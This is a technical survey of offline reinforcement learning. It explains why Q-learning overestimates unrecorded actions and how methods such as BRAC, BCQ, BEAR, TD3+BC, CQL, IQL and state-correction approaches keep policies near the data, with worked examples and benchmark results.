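# Improving beyond the dataset in offline reinforcement learning: policy regularisation, learned world models and causal models

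## Learning from a fixed dataset, and what counts as outside it

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to make sequences of decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. In offline reinforcement learning (offline RL), the program instead learns a decision rule from a fixed set of recorded experience, such as the logs of a factory controller, with no new interaction during training. Older papers call this batch reinforcement learning. Offline RL is most appealing where experiments are expensive or dangerous. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) give the example of medicine in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Hospitals would not let a partly trained program choose treatments, but they already hold long records of what physicians chose and how the patients fared.

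The aim is usually to do better than whoever produced the records. This requires acting differently at least some of the time, and the more the new behaviour differs, the less evidence the records contain about its results. Most methods therefore keep the learned behaviour close to the recorded behaviour. Others fit a simulator or a model of cause and effect to the data and use it to search for improvements. All these methods address the same failure, which takes a few formal definitions to explain.

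### States, actions and values

A standard teaching example is a cart on a track with a pole hinged on top. The *state* describes the situation at one moment, here by the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The *action* is a push to the left or right. The *reward* is a number given after each action, say 1 for every step on which the pole stays up. The probabilities of the possible next states depend only on the current state and action. A problem of this form is called a Markov decision process.

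A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. Policies are judged by their expected *return*, where the return is the sum of rewards collected, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 two steps ahead counts as 8.1. The *Q-value* $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. A network that estimates Q-values is called a *critic*. Choosing the action with the largest Q-value in each state is optimal if the Q-values are the correct ones for the best policy.

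Q-learning, the classic algorithm for finding those values, rests on the Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$. The algorithm takes one transition (a state, an action, a reward and a next state), computes the right-hand side from its current estimates, and moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the result. Updating one estimate from another is called bootstrapping. With continuous actions, such as the torques on a robot's joints, searching over every action is impractical, so actor-critic methods approximate the maximisation by training a second network, the actor, to output actions to which the critic, $Q$, assigns high values.

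In the offline setting, every transition comes from the dataset. The *behaviour policy* is whatever chose the actions in it. It may be one controller or a mixture of human operators, and often nobody can write it down. Q-learning can be applied to such data because it is "off-policy", meaning that its update works the same way whoever chose the action. But off-policy algorithms usually keep collecting new data while they learn, and this matters a great deal.

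### Why Q-learning fails without new data

The Bellman update changes the estimate for a pair $(s,a)$ that occurs in the dataset, but its target uses the estimate for $(s',a')$, where $a'$ comes from the maximisation and the pair may never occur in the dataset. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes this mismatch as the out-of-sample action problem. No update trains the value of a missing pair directly, so its estimate depends on the network's starting weights and how the network generalises.

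In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named the resulting mistake extrapolation error. They also proved that, in problems small enough for a table with one value per state-action pair, Q-learning on a fixed dataset converges to the correct values for a different problem. In that problem, every pair missing from the dataset ends the episode and gives its own initial value estimate as the reward.

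A two-state example illustrates the theorem. An episode starts in state A, where stopping gives a reward of 5 and ends the episode, while continuing gives no reward and leads to state B. In B, a safe action gives a reward of 1, a risky action gives −10, and either one ends the episode. The dataset has many examples of every action except the risky one. The discount factor is 0.9, and the table's initial value for the risky action happens to be 8.

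| State and action | In the dataset? | True value | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stop | yes | 5 | 5 |
| A, go on | yes | 0.9 | 7.2 |
| B, safe | yes | 1 | 1 |
| B, risky | no | −10 | 8 |

The error enters in the second row, where the update for going on gives 0 + 0.9 × max(1, 8) = 7.2 instead of the correct 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Since 7.2 is greater than 5, the learned policy goes on to B and takes the risky action. Its return is 0.9 × (−10) = −9, lower than the 0.9 from the worst episode in the dataset.

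Neither more training nor more data from the same behaviour policy corrects the estimate of 8, because an offline learner cannot try the risky action and observe its reward. An online learner would have tried it, received −10, lowered the estimate and gone back to stopping. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that an overestimate can even be useful online, because it leads the learner to collect data where its knowledge is poor.

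The direction of the error matters too. If the table had started at −8, the maximisation would have ignored the risky action and given the right answer. Because maximisation passes on overestimates and drops underestimates, errors that average out to zero still inflate the values. For example, if ten unrecorded actions are all truly worth 0 and their estimates scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the largest estimate averages about 1.5.

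Neural networks make this worse. In a table the false value stays fixed, but a network uses the same weights for many state-action pairs, so raising one estimate can raise others. Suppose that in the example the weights keep the risky action's value at 1.2 times the value of going on. Each round of updates then multiplies the error by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, and after 50 rounds it has grown about 47-fold. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) show more generally that the error in an estimate is at most the new error introduced by the current update plus $\gamma$ times the largest error at the next step. They trained a standard actor-critic on expert data for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The actor-critic's actual returns were negative while its estimated Q-values were enormous, and a larger dataset did not fix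 the problem.

Fujimoto and colleagues isolated the cause by training two agents at once with the same algorithm on the same growing pool of data, for a million steps on a simulated one-legged hopper. One agent chose the actions, while the other only learned from the results and did far worse in every trial. When given purely expert data, a learner soon drifted to non-expert actions whose values it had overestimated. These results are old and come from old algorithms, but *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) still treats overestimation as a central difficulty for any method that drops its penalties on actions missing from the dataset.

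### Three kinds of novelty

Strictly, the *support* of a dataset is the set of state-action pairs that occur in it. With continuous measurements, almost no exact pair recurs, so in practice researchers consider how close the nearest data are or how dense the data are nearby. Being "out of distribution" (OOD) is then a matter of degree. A policy can also depart from the dataset in three different ways, and the data provide much more evidence about some than others.

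The smallest departure from the dataset is a new sequence of recorded steps. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) call this stitching in *D4RL*. If one trajectory runs from A to B and another from B to C, a learner can combine them into a route from A to C that appears in no single trajectory. Bootstrapping does this without any added mechanism, because it passes the value of reaching C back to B and then to A. A stitched policy can outperform every trajectory in the dataset while taking only recorded actions.

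That picture requires trajectories to cross. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) observe that they almost never do outside small problems. A fly in a room crosses its own path far less often than an ant on a sheet of paper. They distinguish exact stitching, where two pieces share a waypoint, from generalised stitching, where the pieces only pass near each other and the network has to treat similar states as equivalent. They call a test "closed" if the whole solution can stay on states from training, and "open" if good solutions are likely to leave them.

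In their own experiment, agents learned to carry boxes between neighbouring quarters of a board and then had to carry them to the diagonally opposite quarter. Two familiar moves are enough to do this, but an agent that leaves one box halfway while delivering another creates an arrangement that never appeared in training. Performance fell quickly as the number of boxes grew. Larger critic networks helped considerably, and network size mattered more than the choice between bootstrapping and learning from complete returns. The agents learned online, so the result concerns generalisation and provides little evidence about offline training itself. It does suggest that stitching in a rich environment already involves some extrapolation.

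A larger departure is a new action in a familiar state, like the risky action in B, or a new combination of familiar parts. *Compositional Conservatism* (2024) uses the term "out-of-combination" for inputs whose components each fall within the training range although their pairing may not. A cart-and-pole dataset might contain hard pushes on an upright pole and gentle pushes on a leaning one, but no hard push on a leaning pole. Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Extrapolate*, showed that under certain conditions a learner can turn even an input outside the support into a new combination of familiar parts, by rewriting it as a familiar example plus a familiar difference. Recombination can fail when those conditions don't hold. If a hard push has an effect that occurs only when the pole is leaning, the dataset contains no evidence of it, and a recombined prediction will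 be confidently wrong.

A state can also be wholly new, such as a pole leaning further over than in any record, or a cart on a stretch of track that no controller ever used. In such states, a model's predictions depend only on its functional form. Policies reach them easily, because one unfamiliar action tends to lead to an unfamiliar state, where the next choice is worse still. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a known bound for a policy trained to imitate perfect actions. If the policy errs at a rate $\epsilon$ on recorded states, its mistakes over $H$ steps can grow as $H^2\epsilon$. If the learner can also collect correct actions for the states its own behaviour leads to, the bound falls to $H\epsilon$. For 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, the bounds are 100 mistakes and one mistake respectively, ignoring a constant.

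The word "unexplored" can cause confusion in offline reinforcement learning. Exploration ordinarily means trying an action to see what happens, which an offline learner cannot do. When offline RL papers describe behaviour that a method leaves unexplored, they can only mean actions that the optimiser never chooses, either because a penalty or limit keeps the policy near the data or because the actions' estimated values are low. Such actions may well appear in the dataset. If the dataset has no trace of a high-reward region, finding that region may be impossible, and Levine and colleagues assume that this case does not arise.

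### Measuring ignorance and describing causes

A learner that goes beyond its dataset needs some measure of how little it knows. *Epistemic uncertainty* is uncertainty that comes from a lack of data, as opposed to randomness in the world itself. For example, a thousand tosses of a fair coin remove nearly all doubt about its probability of heads, even though the next toss is as random as before.

The usual way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is an *ensemble*, several networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. Where data are plentiful, training forces the networks to agree. Elsewhere they extrapolate differently. Ni and colleagues take the standard deviation of their average predictions:

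$$U(s,a) = \mathrm{std}\big(\mu_1(s,a), \dots, \mu_N(s,a)\big)$$

Their simplest test uses two slot-machine arms and a dataset in which the player pulled only one, which pays out half the time. The ensemble's predictions for that arm cluster near the true rate, while its predictions for the other arm disagree about ten times as much. However, networks with the same design and training data can make the same mistake, in which case their agreement is not evidence that they are right.

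Causal models make a different kind of assumption, about how variables influence one another. A *causal graph* has an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. For the cart and pole, arrows run from the pole's angle, its angular velocity and the push to the angular velocity one step later. In the frictionless textbook version, no arrow runs from the cart's position to the pole, because the pole falls the same way anywhere on the track. A model that uses this graph can therefore predict the pole's motion at a cart position that never occurs in the data. A *structural causal model* also specifies each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. For example, the next angle is the present angle plus the angular velocity times the length of the step, plus noise.

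An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer affect it. Forcing a push to the right is different from looking up the records in which the controller pushed right, since in those records the pole was probably already leaning right. A *counterfactual* concerns one particular moment, such as whether the pole would have stayed up if the push had gone left and the disturbance had been the same. A *confounder* is an unrecorded cause of both action and outcome, such as a gust of wind that the operator felt but no sensor logged. Levine and colleagues describe offline RL as answering counterfactual queries, by which they mean "what if" questions in general. Under the definitions used here, most of these are questions about interventions. Ordinary offline RL can answer them from records only if there are no confounders.

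### The benchmarks and their scores

Most of the evidence comes from three collections of datasets. All three use simulators, so researchers can run the trained policy and measure its true return.

D4RL, from 2020, is the most common. Its locomotion datasets come from policies of graded quality. "Random" data come from an untrained policy and "medium" data from a partly trained one, "medium-replay" holds everything that policy experienced on the way to that level, and "medium-expert" mixes in expert data. Results appear as a normalised score:

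$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}$$

For HalfCheetah, *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a random return of −280.18 and an expert return of 12,135, so a policy that earns 6,000 has a normalised score of 50.6. Scores above 100 are possible because the expert return is a reference value, not a maximum. Fu and colleagues based this value on a trained agent for the locomotion tasks, a hand-designed controller for simple mazes, and an estimate of the maximum possible score for some others. A normalised score also does not directly show whether a policy improved on its data, since a score of 50 is a large gain if the data is poor and a loss if it is good.

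Qin, Gao and colleagues (2021) argued in *NeoRL* that real operators act cautiously and leave small, narrow records. They collected data from policies at roughly 25%, 50% and 75% of expert return, in sets of about 100, 1,000 and 10,000 trajectories, and in most domains added noise to a fifth of the actions. Noise lowers the average return in the dataset, so a learner that only removes the noise appears to improve. They therefore proposed comparing learners with the noise-free behaviour policy, which many of the algorithms they tested did not clearly beat. Current work often uses only part of the collection. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026), for example, reports three locomotion tasks with 1,000 trajectories each. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) describes a 2025 successor, NeoRL2,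 which adds time delays and outside disturbances in tasks modelled on industry, nuclear fusion and healthcare.

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) has 85 datasets across eight types of environment and measures the percentage of attempts that reach a goal. Several of the datasets were built to require recombination. In the "stitch" mazes, each recorded path covers at most four cells, so a learner may have to join up to eight paths. The largest button puzzle has more than 16 million possible button settings. When the benchmark came out, the best of six algorithms steered a four-legged robot through the giant maze in 65% of attempts after training on long paths, and in 2% after training on short ones. Park and colleagues judge that the older AntMaze tasks in D4RL do not test stitching, although Fu and colleagues introduced them for that purpose. OGBench began as a test of reaching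 arbitrary goals, but it includes versions with one fixed goal and an ordinary reward. Studies such as *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) now use these versions to compare standard offline methods.

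## How policy regularisation holds a policy near the data

In the two-state example, the learned policy failed because it chose an action whose estimated value no data had corrected. Policy regularisation discourages or prevents such choices. Some methods penalise the policy for differing from the behaviour policy or restrict the actions it may choose. Others lower the estimated values of unrecorded actions or leave those actions out of training. The methods differ in how far they let the policy move from the data when the critic assigns a high value to a new action.

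### Penalising divergence from the behaviour policy

Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put several early methods into one framework, behaviour-regularised actor-critic (BRAC). In each recorded state $s$, the actor maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \alpha\, D\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\, \pi_b(\cdot|s)\big)$$

Here $\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy, $D$ is a divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ), and $\alpha$ is the weight on the penalty. The penalty can apply only to the actor, or it can also enter the critic's training target, which then becomes $r + \gamma\,(Q(s',a') - \alpha D)$, with $D$ measured at the next state. An action then loses value if it leads to states where the policy departs from the data.

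A common choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_b(a)}$. For a single state with a finite number of actions, the best policy under this penalty has an exact formula. The probabilities must add up to 1, so a Lagrange multiplier $\nu$ enforces that condition. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(a)$ to zero gives

$$Q(a) - \alpha \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_b(a)} - \alpha - \nu = 0$$

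and solving for $\pi(a)$ gives

$$\pi(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_b(a)\,\exp\big(Q(a)/\alpha\big)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The following table applies the formula to three actions.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour probability | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Estimated Q-value | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Learned policy, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Learned policy, $\alpha = 0.25$ | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0 |

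With $\alpha = 1$, each extra unit of Q-value multiplies an action's odds by about 2.7. With $\alpha = 0.25$ the factor is about 55, which turns odds of 9 to 1 against action 2 into 6 to 1 in its favour. A policy under a KL penalty can therefore differ greatly from the behaviour policy. But action 3, which has the highest estimate, keeps a probability of zero for every positive $\alpha$, because the formula multiplies by its behaviour probability, which is zero. Any policy that gives such an action a positive probability has an infinite KL divergence from the behaviour policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about a KL penalty on next states.

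The expected Q-value in this example rises from 1.1 under the behaviour policy to 1.23 and then 1.86. It can approach 2 but never pass it. The penalty depends only on how often the action occurs in the data, so it is the same whether the estimate of 5 is right or wrong. If the estimate is as wrong as the 8 in the two-state example, the penalty has prevented a serious mistake, but if it is right, the policy gives up three fifths of the available value.

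BRAC usually estimates $\pi_b$ by fitting a network to imitate the recorded actions, and measures the policy's divergence from this clone. Wu and colleagues tested four ways of measuring divergence on simulated robots, with a million transitions in each dataset. None was consistently better than the others. Applying the penalty to the critic as well as the actor helped slightly. They tuned the penalty's weight and the actor's learning rate by running the trained policies in the simulator, which a real offline learner cannot do. The learned Q-values were a poor substitute for these simulator tests, even when they stayed within a plausible range.

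A penalty on the actor does not necessarily keep the critic stable. *BRAC+* (2021) shows mathematically that, under mild assumptions, Q-values can still diverge when the policy update includes behaviour regularisation. To address this, it also penalises the critic's gradient.

### Limiting the choice to supported actions

A more direct approach, tabular batch-constrained Q-learning, takes the maximum only over actions recorded in the next state. In the two-state example, this removes the false value of 8, and the policy correctly stops in A. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, if transitions are deterministic and the data consist of whole trajectories, this algorithm finds the best policy that uses only recorded state-action pairs. From any recorded state, that policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy.

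BCQ is the version for continuous actions. A generative model, trained to imitate the data, produces $n$ candidate actions. A second network adjusts each candidate by at most $\Phi$ to raise its Q-value, and the policy takes the adjusted candidate with the highest Q-value. BCQ is plain imitation when $n = 1$ and $\Phi = 0$, and it approaches ordinary Q-learning when $n$ is unlimited and $\Phi$ is as wide as the action range. The published setting is $\Phi = 0.05$, which is small if actions run from −1 to 1.

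Even a small adjustment can move a candidate outside the supported region. Fukazawa, Mundada and Soltani (2026) point out in *RAMAC* that a candidate is safe only if it lies more than $\Phi$ inside that region. When a candidate is closer to the edge, the critic's overestimates may favour an adjustment that takes it outside.

Kumar and colleagues had a different objection to BCQ, that it stays too close to the distribution of the data. If the behaviour policy is nearly random, a learned policy that must resemble it will also act nearly at random, even though the data cover every action well. Their method, BEAR, aims to limit only the support. A policy may not use any action whose behaviour probability is below a threshold $\varepsilon$, but it may divide its probability among the remaining actions in any way. In the table above, a threshold of 0.05 would let the policy take action 2 every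 time and earn the full 2. A threshold of 0.2 would exclude action 2 as well. Their bound on the resulting loss shows that a lower threshold excludes fewer good policies but admits actions with less reliable values.

The density of a continuous behaviour policy is hard to estimate, so BEAR compares sampled actions instead. It limits the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between actions from the learned policy and actions from the behaviour policy. MMD compares how similar samples are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets. When the sets are small, it depends mostly on whether they occupy the same region and much less on how often each action occurs. BEAR worked best with four or five samples. On medium-quality data, the MMD limit gave better returns than a KL penalty.

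Wu and colleagues could not reproduce that advantage after tuning each alternative separately. They also found that the weight on BEAR's constraint kept rising during training, which implies that the policy almost never satisfied the limit and that BEAR was in effect applying a large penalty. They suggested that, in these robot tasks, noise in the recorded actions mainly varies the states visited, while the actions recorded in any one state vary little. Matching the support would then be nearly the same as matching the distribution. They expected the distinction to matter more in smaller state spaces, so a true support limit might still allow more improvement elsewhere.

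### Small steps in a continuous action space

Action 3 is strictly impossible in the table because the actions are discrete. Controllers with continuous actions often draw them from a Gaussian distribution, and a Gaussian has some density everywhere. The KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ is

$$\frac{(\mu - \mu_b)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $\mu$ and $\mu_b$ are their means. With $\sigma = 0.1$, moving the mean by 0.1 costs $0.5\alpha$ and moving it by 0.5 costs $12.5\alpha$. No action is forbidden, and being "outside the support" becomes a question of how many standard deviations away an action lies. If the Q-value rises with the action at a constant slope $g$, the exact formula gives another Gaussian of the same width, shifted by $\sigma^2 g/\alpha$. A steep enough slope can move its centre past every recorded action.

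A Gaussian clone can also give high density to actions outside the data's support. Suppose drivers avoided an obstacle by steering at −0.5 half the time and +0.5 the other half. The best-fitting Gaussian is centred at 0, so it gives the highest density to driving straight into the obstacle. Fukazawa and colleagues avoid this with diffusion and flow policies, which turn random noise into an action through a learned sequence of small changes and can represent separate clusters of actions.

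The choice of divergence also matters in principle. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) explains that KL compares densities point by point and gives poor guidance where two distributions barely overlap. Transport distances instead measure how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the BRAC experiments, however, the Wasserstein distance, which is a transport distance, performed much like three other measures.

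Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the clone and penalised distance directly. Their method, TD3+BC, starts from TD3, a standard actor-critic whose actor outputs a single action. It adds one term to the actor's objective:

$$\lambda\, Q(s,\pi(s)) - \big(\pi(s) - a\big)^2$$

where $a$ is the recorded action. The weight $\lambda$ is 2.5 divided by the average size of the Q-values, so rescaling the rewards leaves the balance unchanged. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes TD3+BC as BRAC with squared error as the actor's penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends it for teaching, because one line contains the central trade-off of offline RL.

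How far the policy moves follows from setting the derivative to zero. If the actions recorded near a state average $\bar a$, the chosen action satisfies

$$\pi(s) = \bar a + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\frac{\partial Q}{\partial a}$$

so the step away from the data is proportional to the critic's slope. Suppose that $\bar a$ is 0.2, the Q-values average 100 in size, and $Q$ rises by 8 per unit of action near the data. Then $\lambda = 0.025$, and the policy moves by $0.0125 \times 8 = 0.1$, to 0.3. It does this whether or not the dataset contains an action of 0.3.

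Now suppose the critic also has a separate peak at 0.9. The squared distance to it is 0.49, so the peak would have to be about 20 higher than the value at 0.2 before jumping there improved the objective. Even then, training would probably miss it, because the actor follows the local slope and would have to cross lower values on the way. A distance penalty thus allows a small step to an unrecorded action, which the KL formula rules out for discrete actions, but the policy usually cannot reach a distant improvement. The pull towards an average also recreates the obstacle problem, since the midpoint between two good actions may be a bad one.

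On 15 D4RL locomotion datasets, TD3+BC had a total normalised score of 979, against 975 for the best competitor, and trained in less than a third of that competitor's time. Changing the constant from 2.5 to 2 or 3 made almost no difference. Some scores fell when it was set to 1, which favoured imitation, or to 4, which favoured the critic. Fujimoto and Gu also reported that, with every offline method they examined, the same trained policy's performance varied far more between episodes than that of policies trained online. They suspected poor generalisation to states missing from the data.

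DOGE, a method from 2022, limits the policy's distance from the data instead of penalising it. It trains a network to predict how far any action lies from those recorded in similar states. It then trains the policy to maximise the Q-value while keeping its average predicted distance within a threshold taken from the recorded actions. The reason for limiting distance is that neural critics tend to be more accurate between and near data points than far from them. DOGE can therefore allow an unrecorded action in a gap between recorded ones, which a strict support limit would exclude.

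### Lowering values and learning only from recorded actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) leaves the actor's objective alone and changes the critic. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add this penalty to the usual Bellman error in each recorded state:

$$\alpha\Big(\log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_b}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)$$

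The first term is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimising it lowers the largest Q-values. The second raises the values of recorded actions. Together, they lower each action's value in proportion to $\exp Q(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s,a')$ minus the action's behaviour probability, and a negative difference raises the value. For the three actions in the table, the fraction is about 0.02, 0.05 and 0.94. Subtracting 0.9, 0.1 and 0 leaves −0.88, −0.05 and +0.94, so the penalty strongly raises the value of action 1, slightly raises that of action 2 and strongly lowers that of action 3.

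Minimising the Bellman error then pulls the values of the recorded actions back towards what their rewards support, which Levine and colleagues call anchoring. Action 3 has no recorded reward to anchor its value, so that value keeps falling until it no longer stands out.

If $\alpha$ is large enough, the critic's estimate of a policy's value is, with high probability, no higher than the true value. This guarantee covers only the average over the policy's actions, so individual Q-values can still be too high, particularly for common actions, whose values the penalty raises. The proof also assumes that the behaviour policy gives every action a positive probability, so it does not cover action 3.

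CQL's penalty affects policies much as a divergence does. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that, without approximation error, the gap between the true and the conservative value is the Pearson chi-squared divergence between the learned and behaviour policies, a sum of squared differences in probability, each divided by the behaviour probability. In a one-step problem, CQL would deduct about $0.19\alpha$ from the value of the milder policy in the table and $6.4\alpha$ from that of the bolder one. Favouring rare actions leads to a large deduction because the behaviour probability is in the denominator. But CQL does not bar any action, and a neural critic that generalises from well-covered neighbours may give an unrecorded action the highest value even after the penalty.

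Implicit Q-learning (IQL) removes the unrecorded actions from value training altogether. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, train a second network $V(s)$ to estimate how good the better recorded actions are. It minimises an asymmetric squared error:

$$L_\tau(u) = \big|\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)\big|\,u^2, \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}(u<0)$ is 1 when $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise. The solution $V$ is called an expectile. With $\tau = 0.5$, the fit is ordinary regression and $V$ is the average Q-value. A larger $\tau$ gives more weight to actions whose Q-value exceeds $V$, and as $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the highest Q-value within the support.

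In the example, where the recorded actions have values 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, $V$ is 1.1 for $\tau = 0.5$, 1.21 for $\tau = 0.7$, 1.5 for $\tau = 0.9$ and 1.92 for $\tau = 0.99$. The calculation never uses the estimate of 5 for action 3. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents $\tau = 0.7$ as a balance between exploiting the best recorded actions and limiting the effect of noise. At that setting, a rare good action has little influence on $V$, which is only 1.21 in the example.

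The critic then learns from the target $r + \gamma V(s')$. Kostrikov and colleagues keep $V$ and $Q$ separate because applying the asymmetric loss directly to observed outcomes would also favour lucky ones, making a mediocre action that once led to a good state look excellent. The $Q$ network first averages over this luck, and the asymmetric loss used to fit $V$ then favours the better actions.

IQL obtains a policy by imitating the recorded actions with weights proportional to $\exp((Q-V)/\alpha)$. Since $V$ is the same for every action in a state, the ideal result is again $\pi_b(a)\exp(Q(a)/\alpha)/Z$, the solution under a KL penalty. IQL protects the critic without an explicit constraint, but its policy extraction step still keeps the policy near the data. Any new action has to come from the policy network generalising between states.

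### Constraining where actions lead

An action that the data don't contain for a given state may still lead to a state that they do contain. *A Policy-Guided Imitation Approach for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a grid where an agent can step to any of eight neighbouring squares and wants the shortest route to the opposite corner. The data contain two roundabout routes and some random moves. If the agent chooses the best recorded move in each square, it takes 11 steps. If it can use any move to reach the best neighbouring square in the data, it takes 7 or 8, because it can take shortcuts that were not recorded from those squares.

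Policy-guided Offline RL (POR) splits each decision between two policies. A guide-policy proposes a good next state, and an execute-policy, trained on recorded transitions, predicts the action that would lead there. The constraint now applies to the guide-policy, whose objective rewards next states for being valuable and for resembling recorded ones.

Xu and colleagues bound the resulting error in the action. Part of the bound grows with the distance between the proposed and recorded next states, multiplied by a measure of how abruptly the required action changes between pairs of states. The argument for extrapolating therefore depends on smooth dynamics, and is weaker where a small difference in state calls for a very different action, as when a foot may or may not touch the ground. POR also applies IQL's asymmetric loss directly to observed outcomes, so in a random environment lucky transitions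 can inflate its value estimates. IQL uses a second network to average out this luck.

These constraints give a policy little guidance on how to act once the system has left the data. A gust of wind or a random transition can push even a well-constrained policy into a state outside the dataset, where ordinary training has not shaped its actions. In tests on HalfCheetah, Mao and colleagues found that policies trained with CQL and TD3+BC tended to enter states outside the dataset that had very low value.

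Their method, SCAS, trains the policy to return to states in the data. It adds random noise to a recorded state, uses a learned dynamics model to predict where the policy's action would lead from there, and rewards the policy when the prediction matches the next state in the data. Each example has a weight of $\exp(\alpha V(s'))/\exp(\alpha V(s))$, so transitions to more valuable states count for more. Without the weights, a policy trained on poor data would learn to return to poor states. Mao and colleagues proved that, at recorded states, the policy that maximises this term stays within the dataset's support. The same regulariser thus discourages unfamiliar actions and corrects unfamiliar states. It needs predictions only one step ahead, so errors don't accumulate over long rollouts.

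In *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (AAAI 2026), Jiang, Jiang and Tan object that steering towards particular recorded next states is needlessly rigid. Their method, Density-Aware Safety Perception (DASP), rewards any action whose predicted result lies where the data are dense. The reward is capped, so once the density is sufficient, the policy gains nothing from seeking more common states. The policy chooses between well-covered regions using the usual Q-value term.

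DASP averaged 89.0 on 15 D4RL locomotion datasets, compared with 76.3 for SCAS and 86.2 for the strongest earlier method compared. On six AntMaze tasks, DASP scored 68.6 and SCAS 68.5. Jiang and colleagues criticise SCAS for depending on the accuracy of a dynamics model, but DASP also has to predict the next state before it can estimate the density there, and a wrong prediction could train either policy to take the wrong actions. Both methods create their practice states by adding noise to recorded ones, so they train the policy to recover from small departures and provide little evidence of whether it can recover from large ones.

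## Whether the constraint leaves reward behind: theory and measurements

In the earlier three-action example, the KL penalty with $\alpha = 1$ led to an expected value of 1.23. Always taking action 2 would earn 2, and action 3, which is missing from the data, would earn 5 if its estimate is right. The penalty therefore lowers the expected value by 0.77 relative to action 2, the best action within the data's support, and perhaps by another 3 relative to action 3.

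A learner can recover the loss of 0.77 by making better use of the records it has. To recover the loss of 3, it needs a reason to trust an estimate that hasn't been tested against any record, and if that estimate is wrong, the extra reward was never available.

### What pessimism guarantees

The main theoretical results concern pessimism, which lowers value estimates where the data are thin. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analysed an algorithm for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Pessimistic value iteration (PEVI) works backwards from the last step and computes

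$$\hat Q_h(s,a) = \hat r_h(s,a) + \hat{\mathbb{E}}\big[\hat V_{h+1}(s')\big] - \Gamma_h(s,a)$$

Hats mark estimates from the data, $\hat V_{h+1}$ is the estimated value of the best action at the next step, and $\Gamma_h$ is a margin of error. With high probability, the margin must cover the estimation error for every state and action at once. The policy takes the action with the highest $\hat Q_h$.

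Jin, Yang and Wang split the policy's loss, compared with the optimal policy, into two main parts. One is overestimation along the path that the learned policy takes. The other is underestimation along the path that the optimal policy takes. Overestimation is the harder part to control, because the same data determine both the policy and the errors, so the policy tends to choose actions whose values are too high by chance. Subtracting $\Gamma_h$ removes this part. On the optimal path, each step's estimate can then be too low by up to $2\Gamma_h$, once for the original error and once for the penalty. The resulting guarantee is

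$$V^*(s) - V^{\hat\pi}(s) \;\le\; 2\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

where the expectation follows the optimal policy $\pi^*$.

In a small problem with deterministic transitions, $\Gamma_h$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N+1}$, where $N$ is the number of records of the state-action pair. If the optimal route has ten steps and the dataset has 10,000 records of each, the ten terms add up to about 0.1, ignoring the constant factor. If one of the ten pairs is missing from the data, its term is 1 and the sum rises to about 1.09. The bound does not depend on how many records there are away from the optimal route.

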